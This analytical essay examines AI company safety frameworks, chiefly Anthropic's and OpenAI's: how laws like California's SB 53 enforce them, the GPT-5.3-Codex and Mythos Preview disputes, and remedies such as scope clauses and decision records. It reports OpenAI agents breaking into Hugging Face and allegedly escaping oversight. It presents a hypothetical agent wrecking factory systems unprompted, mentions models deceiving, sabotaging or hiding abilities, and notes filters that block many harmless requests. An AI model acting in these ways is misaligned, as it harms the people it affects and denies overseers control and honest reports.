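Anthropic had to defend the release of Opus 4 against a promise that was no longer in its framework. This is a documented case of outside adoption, because a journalist used the framework to judge the company by a standard it no longer accepted. Anthropic responded with an explanation but kept Opus 4, which was already on sale, on the market.

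Wildeford thinks public outrage and the threat of government action can give voluntary promises some force, as long as people keep paying attention. If they stop, a company can withdraw a promise with few immediate consequences. This pressure is therefore likely to be strongest for a famous model or a well-known pledge, and weakest for routine updates like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

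### Did rivals copy Anthropic?

Anthropic says that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt frameworks within months, and that some companies have built biological-weapons filters similar to its ASL-3 defences. The frameworks share a structure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes if-then commitments as a key part of them. It adds that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show the models had crossed a threshold.

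Amodei describes how such imitation might work. Many of the people Anthropic hires choose it because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This mechanism is believable because AI companies compete hard for researchers. It would also let a framework influence a rival that never agreed to follow it. But Amodei doesn't name a practice or a company that copied one, and he has an interest in showing that Anthropic improves the whole industry. A rival's recruiters might also show interest in a practice without their managers adopting it.

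Governments were seeking similar commitments before Anthropic published its first policy. The first seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, two months before that policy. Wang and colleagues note that the companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that its ASL-2 deployment measures overlapped substantially with the White House commitments.

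Anthropic did not claim to have invented the idea. It cited METR's scheme and wrote that its commitments were also in the spirit of policy proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States. Other companies could have drawn on the same sources and written similar documents without copying Anthropic.

Anthropic's influence is most plausible for OpenAI's first framework, which came out three months after Anthropic's, when there were few other examples to learn from. The evidence is weaker for Google DeepMind, whose framework came out in the same month as the Seoul summit.

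By February 2025, government schedules explain much more. Wildeford, writing from the AI Action Summit in Paris, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, as well as an update from Google DeepMind. These documents came within the same few weeks, which for most of the companies probably had more to do with the deadline from Seoul and the attention of a summit than with what job candidates told them.

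Anthropic's example and government pressure may have worked together. Governments could more easily ask every company for a framework once Anthropic had shown that a company could publish one and stay in business. To separate the two influences, researchers would need internal drafts, or evidence that rivals copied details found only in Anthropic's policy.

A company can also copy the document more easily than the practice. Thomas thinks the early policies were meant to lead to regulation, and gives "somewhat limited substantive uptake at other companies" as one reason they didn't. Imitation also makes each framework less informative. When only Anthropic had a framework, publishing it set the company apart from its rivals. Now that a dozen companies have published one, a job candidate or customer has to look at what each company does to tell them apart.

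Rivals could copy version 3.0 as well. thezvi expects it to make others less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and to encourage those who want to move ahead regardless. Karnofsky hopes other companies will adopt similar policies and compete on the quality of their Risk Reports and safety goals instead of the strictness of their promises. But he acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the flexibility to do the right thing also lets a company do nothing, and that the policy's text does little to ensure the reports are good.

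## What changes when laws refer to company frameworks?

Public anger did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. A law can add the threat of fines for breaking a published framework, as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has done since January 2026. The act largely lets each company decide what its framework promises.

### How a voluntary text becomes enforceable

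Suppose a developer announces that it will test every new model for hacking skills before release. If it later skips a test, it may face nothing worse than bad publicity. SB 53 changes this in four steps:

1. The developer must publish a framework that explains how it will prevent catastrophic risks. It includes its promise about hacking tests.
2. It must then follow the framework, and must not make misleading statements about whether it has.
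3. It releases a model without the test. This breaks the law even if the model never harms anyone.
4. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty.

Legislators never had to decide whether hacking tests were a good idea. The developer could have promised less in the first step. It can still revise the framework before its next release, although SB 53 requires it to publish any material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, considers this a very low standard. He told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, that the requirement is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not violate it.

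New York and the European Union have taken similar approaches. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that all nine include duties to adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and reduce them. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU AI Act.

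| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Safety chapter of the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report critical safety incidents; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Adopt and apply a framework; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |
| Dates | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
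| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Harms covered | Mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks and AI acting without human control | Similar to California's | Also large-scale manipulation and violations of rights |

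California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely heavily on the company's own evidence. California's legislators added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the bill passed. New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act. Under both laws, developers need only disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois has approved a law, SB 315, that requires outside evaluation.

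### Two meanings of catastrophic risk

When a law defines the risks that a framework must cover, its definition may differ from the company's. Anthropic says in a footnote to version 3.4 of its policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not as any statute defines it. Its separate compliance framework addresses SB 53's definition, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage.

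In a hypothetical case, an AI agent used to maintain software breaks into the control systems of three battery factories without anyone telling it to. It overheats the machinery and destroys equipment worth $1.4 billion. Nobody is hurt, insurers pay, and carmakers lose several months of production, but the world economy keeps functioning.

This cyberattack meets the legal definition because it did more than $1 billion of damage. It probably isn't catastrophic in the ordinary sense Anthropic uses, since Anthropic's examples are existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic's voluntary policy also has no threshold for hacking ability. The compliance framework would therefore have to address the risk of such an attack, while the better-known voluntary policy could leave it out.

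Anthropic's policy may also cover dangers that the legal definition leaves out. Suppose automated research gives one country such a lead in weapons that the balance of power collapses over three years, without any single incident that kills 50 people. Anthropic's policy is meant for that kind of danger, but the legal definition requires a single incident, so it probably would not apply.

Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, anyone claiming spillover at Anthropic has had to show that neither the company's voluntary policy nor its framework under the law required the decision. If Anthropic delayed the agent for a month to strengthen its defences against hacking, someone who had read only the voluntary policy might call the delay spillover, but it could equally be compliance with the SB 53 framework. The same doubt applies to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld three months after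 the law took effect. The company said its voluntary policy did not require this, but it did not rule out the SB 53 framework.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 by departing from its framework came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and wrote in its system card that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out, so it activated safeguards designed to obstruct attackers.

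OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards against a High-cyber model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release, and that SB 53 had made the framework's requirements legally binding.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with the law. It argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card.

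Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company therefore could not prove the new one lacked this ability.

OpenAI seems to have treated uncertainty differently in the two halves of its argument. It applied the safeguards against attackers because it could not rule out High cyber ability. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but relied on substitute tests and expert judgement to conclude that no further safeguards were necessary. That may have been a sensible reading of the evidence, but OpenAI published its clarification with the model, too late to help anyone who had relied on the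 earlier text.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No ruling, fine or settlement over the complaint appears to have become public since. The complaint is an example of outside adoption, because the Midas Project used OpenAI's own framework as a legal standard against the company. The release itself is not spillover, since the dispute is about risks and safeguards that the framework covers.

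Before SB 53, a company could dismiss such criticism more easily, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it called its original policy "outdated". OpenAI, by contrast, had to argue that it had complied with its current framework. But GPT-5.3-Codex stayed on the market during the dispute, and no public evidence suggests that the law changed how OpenAI released it.

### Lawsuits that use older laws

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, while the models were still undergoing internal tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reported that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in.

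In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. It wanted to define these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The change would bring the Hugging Face attack within the law, but not necessarily other harm that an unreleased model could do. The legislative session was almost over, and it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act.

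State officials meanwhile turned to laws much older than AI frameworks. On 3 August, fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they asked OpenAI to preserve all material on any policy or procedure for keeping its model evaluations safe. The letter does not name a safety framework, but the material would presumably include relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework and internal records of how staff applied it.

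The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop internal evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it showed it could run them responsibly. Such tests help a company find out whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, so a safety framework may call for the same tests that the attorneys general want to halt.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes his allegation that OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

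The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part, because a breach of another law can support an unfair competition claim in California. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) described the main allegation as developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public.

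The state's deception claim matters for frameworks even if the state never cites one. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. If a court accepts that argument, a company could be liable for a misleading safety promise wherever it appears, including in a framework that SB 53 does not cover.

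OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards it had produced since the attack. The suit's claims remain allegations, and the case was two weeks old at the end of November.

The Florida Attorney General's Office also sued OpenAI in June, before the Hugging Face attack, under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether an AI safety framework is a binding promise. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business claims across the United States, does not seem to have brought a public case that relies on such a framework.

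### Do enforceable promises become weaker promises?

A fine should make a framework more informative, because an insincere company has more to lose by publishing one. But the effect depends on how easily the company can change the text. In the earlier signalling example, a careless company gained 10 from a promise to hold back dangerous models. It lost 12 through public anger if it broke the promise, but revising the promise in time reduced the loss to 4.

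Suppose a law adds a fine of 5 for breaking the promise. Breaking it now costs 17, but revising it still costs 4, so the careless company promises, revises and comes out 6 ahead, as before. If the company must also publish and defend each revision, and this raises the cost of revising to 11, it would end up 1 behind. A duty to explain changes could therefore deter careless promises more effectively than the fine.

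The law may also discourage a careful company from making an ambitious promise that it would have kept. Suppose this company too gains 10 from the promise and loses 2 in flexibility, but now expects legal costs of 9 because a prosecutor might seize on an honest mistake or an unclear sentence. It would lose 1 overall. If a modest promise gains it 5 and loses it 2 in total, the company comes out 3 ahead and will publish that one instead.

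A company can limit its legal exposure by promising less, writing more vaguely, or putting its enforceable promises in one document and its ambitious ones in another. Changes since January 2026, mostly Anthropic's, offer some evidence on each approach.

Anthropic cited competition and ambiguous evidence when it dropped its implied promise to pause alone, and Holden Karnofsky's account of the pressure under the old policy supports that explanation. The timing looks suspicious because SB 53 had taken effect less than two months earlier, but Anthropic also had a compliance framework for that law. If the legal duty applied only to that framework, the company did not need to weaken its voluntary policy to avoid a fine, though it says the policy may serve some regulatory requirements.

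There is less sign of growing vagueness in Anthropic's revisions after the February rewrite. In July, the company made its threshold for automated research more specific by stating that constant or slowing AI progress does not meet it, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. It also committed to disclosing, at a high level, when it redacts a public Risk Report. But it now promises fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance. It attributed this change to the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth, not to the law.

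OpenAI's clarification of its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex is better evidence that vague wording has legal value. The company could benefit from the ambiguity in its framework even if it was unintentional. If regulators accept such explanations, other companies will learn that an imprecise requirement is legally safer than a precise one.

The clearest evidence is that companies split their frameworks into separate documents. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework as well as its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework as well as its Preparedness Framework. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic has shown it will make one submission for the law and another "for real".

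A less cynical explanation is that legal definitions differ too much for a single document to work well. European rules cover manipulation and violations of rights, while American rules focus on mass deaths and very expensive damage. A company that added every legal category to its main policy might obscure the dangers it worries about most, which is close to the reason Anthropic gives. Separate documents can still confuse the public, who may assume that the law enforces the better-known one.

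### Turning company practice into legislation

Frameworks have influenced lawmakers and given them something to enforce. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 after strong industry opposition. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement.

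Before SB 53 passed, Dario Amodei argued for putting existing practice into law. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported in June 2025 that he wanted a national standard requiring developers to adopt and disclose policies for testing their models. He wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did something similar, but that legal incentives might become necessary because companies could become less willing to be open as their models grew more powerful.

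Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 goes beyond disclosure and proposes five principles for legislation. He describes Anthropic's recent voluntary actions, including its delays, as "first steps" towards following these principles, and hopes to formalise those steps over time. He presents this as part of a "Race to the Top", his term for companies imitating one another. The proposals, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes in more detail, are considerably stricter than what Anthropic does voluntarily.

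| Proposed legal requirement | Anthropic's voluntary practice |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments before a company trains advanced models or deploys them internally | Risk Reports every three to six months, with separate analyses of some models |
| Independent safety tests, with government power to block unsafe models | Outside testing, but executives make the final decision |
| Evaluators inside companies with access like that of employees | Work with such evaluators has begun |
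| A possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps build its successors | An experiment with a 14-day wait, with safety research exempt |
| Safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further | A delay of at least six weeks to the next pretraining run |

The voluntary steps still have some value as a model despite the gap. Anthropic can find out in 14 days whether a waiting period is workable, and legislators could then ask for a longer one with better evidence about its drawbacks. But a company chooses which practices to try, and it has little reason to demonstrate one that would let outsiders stop its launches, so laws that follow company practice too closely may not give outsiders that power.

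thezvi thinks that companies are not giving embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He likes the idea of mandatory risk reports but doesn't see how to write a requirement that an unwilling company couldn't game. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but told readers to judge Anthropic by its lobbying. He said the only federal bill the company had supported was an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

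Others consider the proposals too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, argues that they would still allow AI progress to accelerate dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. OpenAI has asked for a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development.

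Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, worry that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". The law, rather than a company's own framework, would then create the permission effect. As a partial answer, Amodei proposes in his essay that companies remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI safety law. A developer whose agent wrecked a battery factory could still have to pay for the damage after passing every required test.

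## How can unintended use of a framework be limited?

Anthropic's weapons filters gave its engineers a head start on detecting hacking, a benefit worth keeping. A product team that skips a child-safety review because the underlying model passed a weapons test is also relying on the framework outside its scope, but with much worse results. A company could prevent both only by forbidding staff to learn anything from its framework. A more sensible aim is for anyone who uses the framework outside its scope to do so knowingly and record a reason that colleagues can challenge.

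Spillover that makes a company more cautious can also be harmful. Dario Amodei wrote, in a reply to a critic reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that a biology filter that misses very little also blocks many harmless requests. Biologists joke about how restrictive Anthropic's filters are, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

A company that extends its framework to a new use by analogy needs a separate justification for that use. Suppose a filter checks a million requests, ten of them dangerous. If it catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it stops about ten dangerous requests and 10,000 harmless ones. That may be worthwhile when a single dangerous request could contribute to a pandemic. If engineers copied the same settings to catch fake product reviews, customers would face the same inconvenience for far less benefit.

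### Saying where the framework stops

A scope clause can limit the permission effect by stating what a pass does not cover. It can also make it less risky for staff to do extra analysis. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy allows the company to include additional models in a Risk Report voluntarily, but adds that "such inclusion does not expand the commitments below." Staff can therefore analyse an unusual model without creating a duty to analyse every similar one. Without that clause, a cautious lawyer might tell them to leave the model out.

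A scope clause is more useful if it gives the reason for each exclusion and names the policy and the person responsible for the excluded danger. Anthropic gave no reason when it removed cyber operations from its policy in February 2026, so GovAI's researchers had to guess that the company thought hacking was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* accepts that hacking may not be catastrophic enough on its own, but still finds it odd that the August report omits hacking from its main threats.

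A company can also limit unintended use by stating that it may do more than its framework requires. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy listed two situations in which the company must delay, which could have left readers unsure whether it had ruled out pausing in others. In version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development or take similar measures whenever it considers them appropriate. It said that readers had pointed out unclear language and that it already had this freedom under version 3.0.

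The statement counters the argument that the company has no grounds for delaying a launch if the framework doesn't call for a delay. Five days after adding the statement, Anthropic announced that it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview, although its policy did not require it to. But the statement only allows the company to delay a launch, so a manager who wants to launch is still free to go ahead.

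Separate documents mainly help when outsiders adopt a framework, because they make it harder to mistake an aspiration for a commitment. Anthropic now lists its own plans and its recommendations for the industry in separate columns. According to a footnote, the column of plans only summarises commitments made elsewhere.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is also separate, and the company archives each goal that it completes or meaningfully changes. The entry for its automated jailbreak-finding system shows the goal's wording on 19 February 2026, its original target date, and when Anthropic completed the goal and removed it from the Roadmap. Readers can use the entry to check whether Anthropic made the goal easier before completing it.

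A company with several documents, however, can leave a danger out of all of them. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to thezvi, Amodei defended both the compliance framework and the rewritten voluntary policy as necessary for flexibility. The company could at least publish a one-page index showing which document covers each danger and stage of deployment, and which provisions are binding.

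### The dispute over "publicly deploy"

An undefined term can leave it unclear when a framework's requirement applies, as happened with Mythos Preview. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy did not define "publicly deploy". When the company publicly deployed a model it determined was "significantly more capable", it had to publish a discussion of how the model changed the analysis in its latest Risk Report. Anthropic published this discussion on 7 April, the day it announced Mythos Preview. Its launch partners had already had access for weeks, and critics argued that this was a public deployment, which would make the discussion late.

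The critics' best evidence was that Anthropic had cited this duty in its system card when explaining the April release, even though only selected organisations could use the model. If that release was public, it is hard to see why an earlier release to a smaller group of selected organisations was not. The launch partners also maintain software that much of the internet depends on, so a misbehaving model could do more damage there than with most ordinary customers. And if partner access was neither public nor internal deployment, the policy did not require any such discussion for it.

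In Anthropic's defence, people ordinarily call a product public when anyone can get it, which was not true of Mythos Preview even after the announcement. The company might have drafted the passage in the system card when it still planned a general release, or without thinking about partner access. Under that ordinary meaning of "public", the clause did not yet require a discussion, but Anthropic published one anyway.

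The critics have the better argument about consistency, but Anthropic's reading is closer to ordinary usage. Version 3.0 did not define the term, so neither point settles the matter. Some critics thought the delay mattered little for safety. They worried more about whether a company that might miss a simple publishing deadline could follow its own rules when decisions became harder.

A similar question came up about the 30-day rule for internal models. In version 3.0 of the policy, the rule applied to models that could pose "significant risks above and beyond" those of Anthropic's public models, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the very low but increased misalignment risk from Mythos Preview was significant. The policy also set no deadline for deciding this, so the company could delay the start of the 30 days by not deciding.

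Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to either charge. It has changed the wording, but did not present the change as a response. Version 3.3, in May, revised the rules for these separate analyses. Under version 3.4, the internal duty applies when a model's risks significantly exceed those of every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly. This wording makes the comparison clearer, but Anthropic still does not define "publicly deploy" or set a deadline for the determination.

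Without a definition of "public deployment", nobody can apply the first test for spillover, which is whether the policy required the decision. If partner access counted as public deployment, Anthropic's risk discussion was required and came late. If it didn't, Anthropic voluntarily applied a reporting practice to a limited release outside the policy. The table compares three definitions the policy could have used.

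| A model is publicly deployed when... | When Mythos Preview would have qualified | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone outside the company can use it | When the first outsider got access, before 7 April | Might discourage early access for outside safety testers |
| Outsiders can use it for their own work, beyond testing it for the company | When launch partners began using it, apparently weeks before 7 April | The company must distinguish testing from ordinary use |
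| Any member of the public can sign up for it | Not in April | Leaves powerful models unreported while only partners have them |

The second definition fits the danger best, because a model can do damage once an organisation relies on it, whether or not the public can buy it. This definition would also let Anthropic send unfinished models to outside testers.

A definition can clarify a disagreement without resolving it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework set the threshold for automated research at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year." This could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the overall pace of progress, and version 3.1 specified the overall pace. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years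 into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less.

Anthropic revised the threshold again in July and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize." Zinner quotes an amended share prospectus in which the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met it. Outsiders can now argue about whether progress has doubled without first having to settle what should double.

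### Harms that the framework leaves out

The permission effect is most likely at launch, when each team can assume that another has checked for a problem. In a release review for harms outside the framework, one person would list the serious harms that the framework's tests did not cover. For each harm, that person would need evidence from another team or a signed decision to accept the risk. With a companion app for teenagers, the reviewer would ask who had tested long conversations with young users, and would not accept passing the weapons tests as an answer.

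OpenAI moved in this direction after a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, when it promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour. Such a review depends on people thinking of the right harms. If the list grows in an attempt to cover everything, busy staff will tick the boxes without much thought, and may then treat this second review as clearance for whatever the list omitted. The reviewer also needs the power to delay a launch, or the company can overrule any doubts, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

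Employees may notice a gap before any reviewer does. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting breaches, which had taken effect internally in February. It added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. An employee who isn't sure whether the framework covers a decision can therefore ask without accusing anyone.

If a formal complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate complaints promptly, protect the employee from retaliation, and promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

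These channels deal with possible breaches of the policy, so they are of limited use against the permission effect. A team that skips a fraud review because its model passed the biology tests may not have broken any rule in the framework, so an employee who objects may have no breach to report. The company could invite questions about scope through the same channels and circulate the answers without names. Several questions about the same harm would suggest that someone needs to take responsibility for addressing it.

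### Publishing reasons and revising on schedule

When a company extends its framework by analogy or reuses its procedures, outsiders can usually see only the resulting decision. They could recognise the framework's influence more easily if the company published its actual reason for the decision. Anthropic partly did this when it explained that its policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview.

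Amodei gave a fuller reason in his October reply to Calvin, where he said Anthropic had waited until June to make such models generally available because it had stronger cyber safeguards by then. If Anthropic had published that condition in April, outside testers could have checked whether the safeguards were ready, and anyone could have asked whether the June date had more to do with sales.

Amodei's explanation of the later delay to pretraining was also incomplete. He attributed the delay to the higher standards that Mathur describes, but did not say whether those standards came from the policy's recommendations. One more sentence explaining this would have shown whether the framework had influenced the decision.

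A company explaining a decision can still choose the reason that makes it look best, especially months later. It may also have good grounds for withholding some details, such as those that would reveal a security flaw. An internal record dated before the decision would be harder to embellish, and the company could publish a summary once the danger had passed.

Scheduled revisions would limit the gradual expansion of a framework's use as staff apply it to one new subject after another. At each revision, staff would list the decisions in which they had used the framework outside its scope. They could then write each of these uses into the framework, move it to another policy or stop it.

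In March 2025, Anthropic promised to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. After the 2026 rewrite, it revised the policy four times in less than five months, at intervals of 27 to 43 days. Some of the changes fixed ambiguities, but frequent unscheduled revisions make it hard for readers to know which rules applied to a model. Anthropic's update page listed marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for version 3.0, which changed the most.

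Anthropic is considering a further update to keep humans in control of developing its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report from November.

A fixed revision schedule could delay the response to a new danger that appears just after a revision. To avoid this, a company could tighten its rules at any time but loosen them only on scheduled dates. It could also hold models already under review to the earlier, stricter rules. Managers would then have less reason to rewrite a threshold because a particular model was about to cross it.

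### Outside reviewers and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Outside reviewers are most useful against threshold avoidance, because they don't lose sales if a model turns out to be dangerous. They may also notice what the company misses. According to UA.News, Anthropic acknowledged in its share filing that it had not always been quick to recognise when its model development sped up significantly.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) then published an updated review alongside the original and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines described in the update. Outsiders could therefore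 see both the criticism and the expected correction, which is an advantage over internal review.

METR's later review, of the August report, shows the limits of this remedy. It concerned models as they stood on 15 July but appeared on 5 November, and Anthropic released new models four days later. Anthropic could also remove non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material.

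For METR's wider study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic shared internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and let the reviewers interview employees. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He thought the redactions were right because the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust the reviewers on some of the most important points.

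Reviewers also need some independence from the companies they assess. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for this work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. A reviewer that takes no money but depends on access still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

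METR reviewed only the sections on automated research. A customer might wrongly take its agreement that risks were low as approval of a model's hacking safeguards, just as a product team might rely on the wrong test. Reviewers could make this misreading less likely by listing on the first page what they did not examine.

Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust more influence over outside review in version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026. Under version 3.0, the company only had to consult the Trust when choosing reviewers. The Trust gained three powers:

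- It can request an outside review of a Risk Report or of particular sections. The review can be public or private.
- It must approve the reviewers that Anthropic selects.
- It receives regular briefings on matters related to the Risk Reports, including model training, tests of dangerous abilities, safeguards and risk analyses.

The Trust could therefore order a review of a report that executives considered finished, or reject a reviewer it thought too friendly to the company. According to thezvi, the Trust had not used its power to request a review as of August, and he urged it to do so next time. The power covers only Risk Reports, so the Trust cannot use it to have outsiders examine a decision, such as withholding Mythos Preview, unless a report discusses that decision. If the Trust chooses a private review, the public may learn nothing from it.

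OpenAI's closest equivalent to Anthropic's Trust is its board, which can reverse its leaders' decisions and has a committee to oversee safety. The board has more direct power over a launch than the Trust normally has under the policy. The Trust's new powers concern who checks the evidence, which matters because a board that relies on executives for information may not know when to intervene.

### A one-page decision record

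A company could combine several of these remedies in a short record of each difficult launch. Suppose its framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. It has trained a model called Tern 2 that is unusually good at working out where someone took a photograph. The record, dated a week before the launch, might look like this:

| Question | Entry for Tern 2, 3 March |
|---|---|
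| What did the framework require? | Tests in all three areas. The results were well below the thresholds, so it required no extra safeguards or delay. |
| What did those tests leave out? | Stalking and harassment. |
| What else did staff consider? | The privacy team tried 50 photographs taken inside volunteers' homes, and the model identified the street in 31 cases. Staff considered a full release, a delay to the whole model, and a release that refuses to locate private homes. |
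| What did the company decide, and why? | Release on 10 March, with the model refusing to locate private homes, because a stalker could use it to find a victim. |
| What did staff borrow from the framework? | Two testers, and the practice of adding safeguards when they cannot rule out serious harm. They did not use its thresholds. |
| Who decided? | The head of product, on the privacy lead's advice. The framework committee saw the results but did not vote. |
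| Who disagreed? | One engineer, who pointed out that journalists locate homes in photographs to verify reports of war damage. |
| Does this set a precedent? | Every later model that can analyse images must take the photograph test. The refusal applies only to Tern 2, and the privacy lead will review it by 1 June. |

A reader can apply the three tests for spillover to this record. The framework did not require the restriction, but staff used its testers and one of its principles. They might have reached the same decision without it, since the privacy team had its own evidence and an obvious reason to act. The record therefore shows that the framework had some influence on the decision, but not that it kept stalkers from using the model.

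The entry on precedent prevents two mistakes. Without it, someone might argue six months later that the next image model must refuse the same requests because Tern 2 did, even if journalists had since shown that those refusals caused serious problems. Someone else might assume that the next model doesn't need a photograph test because Tern 2 already had one.

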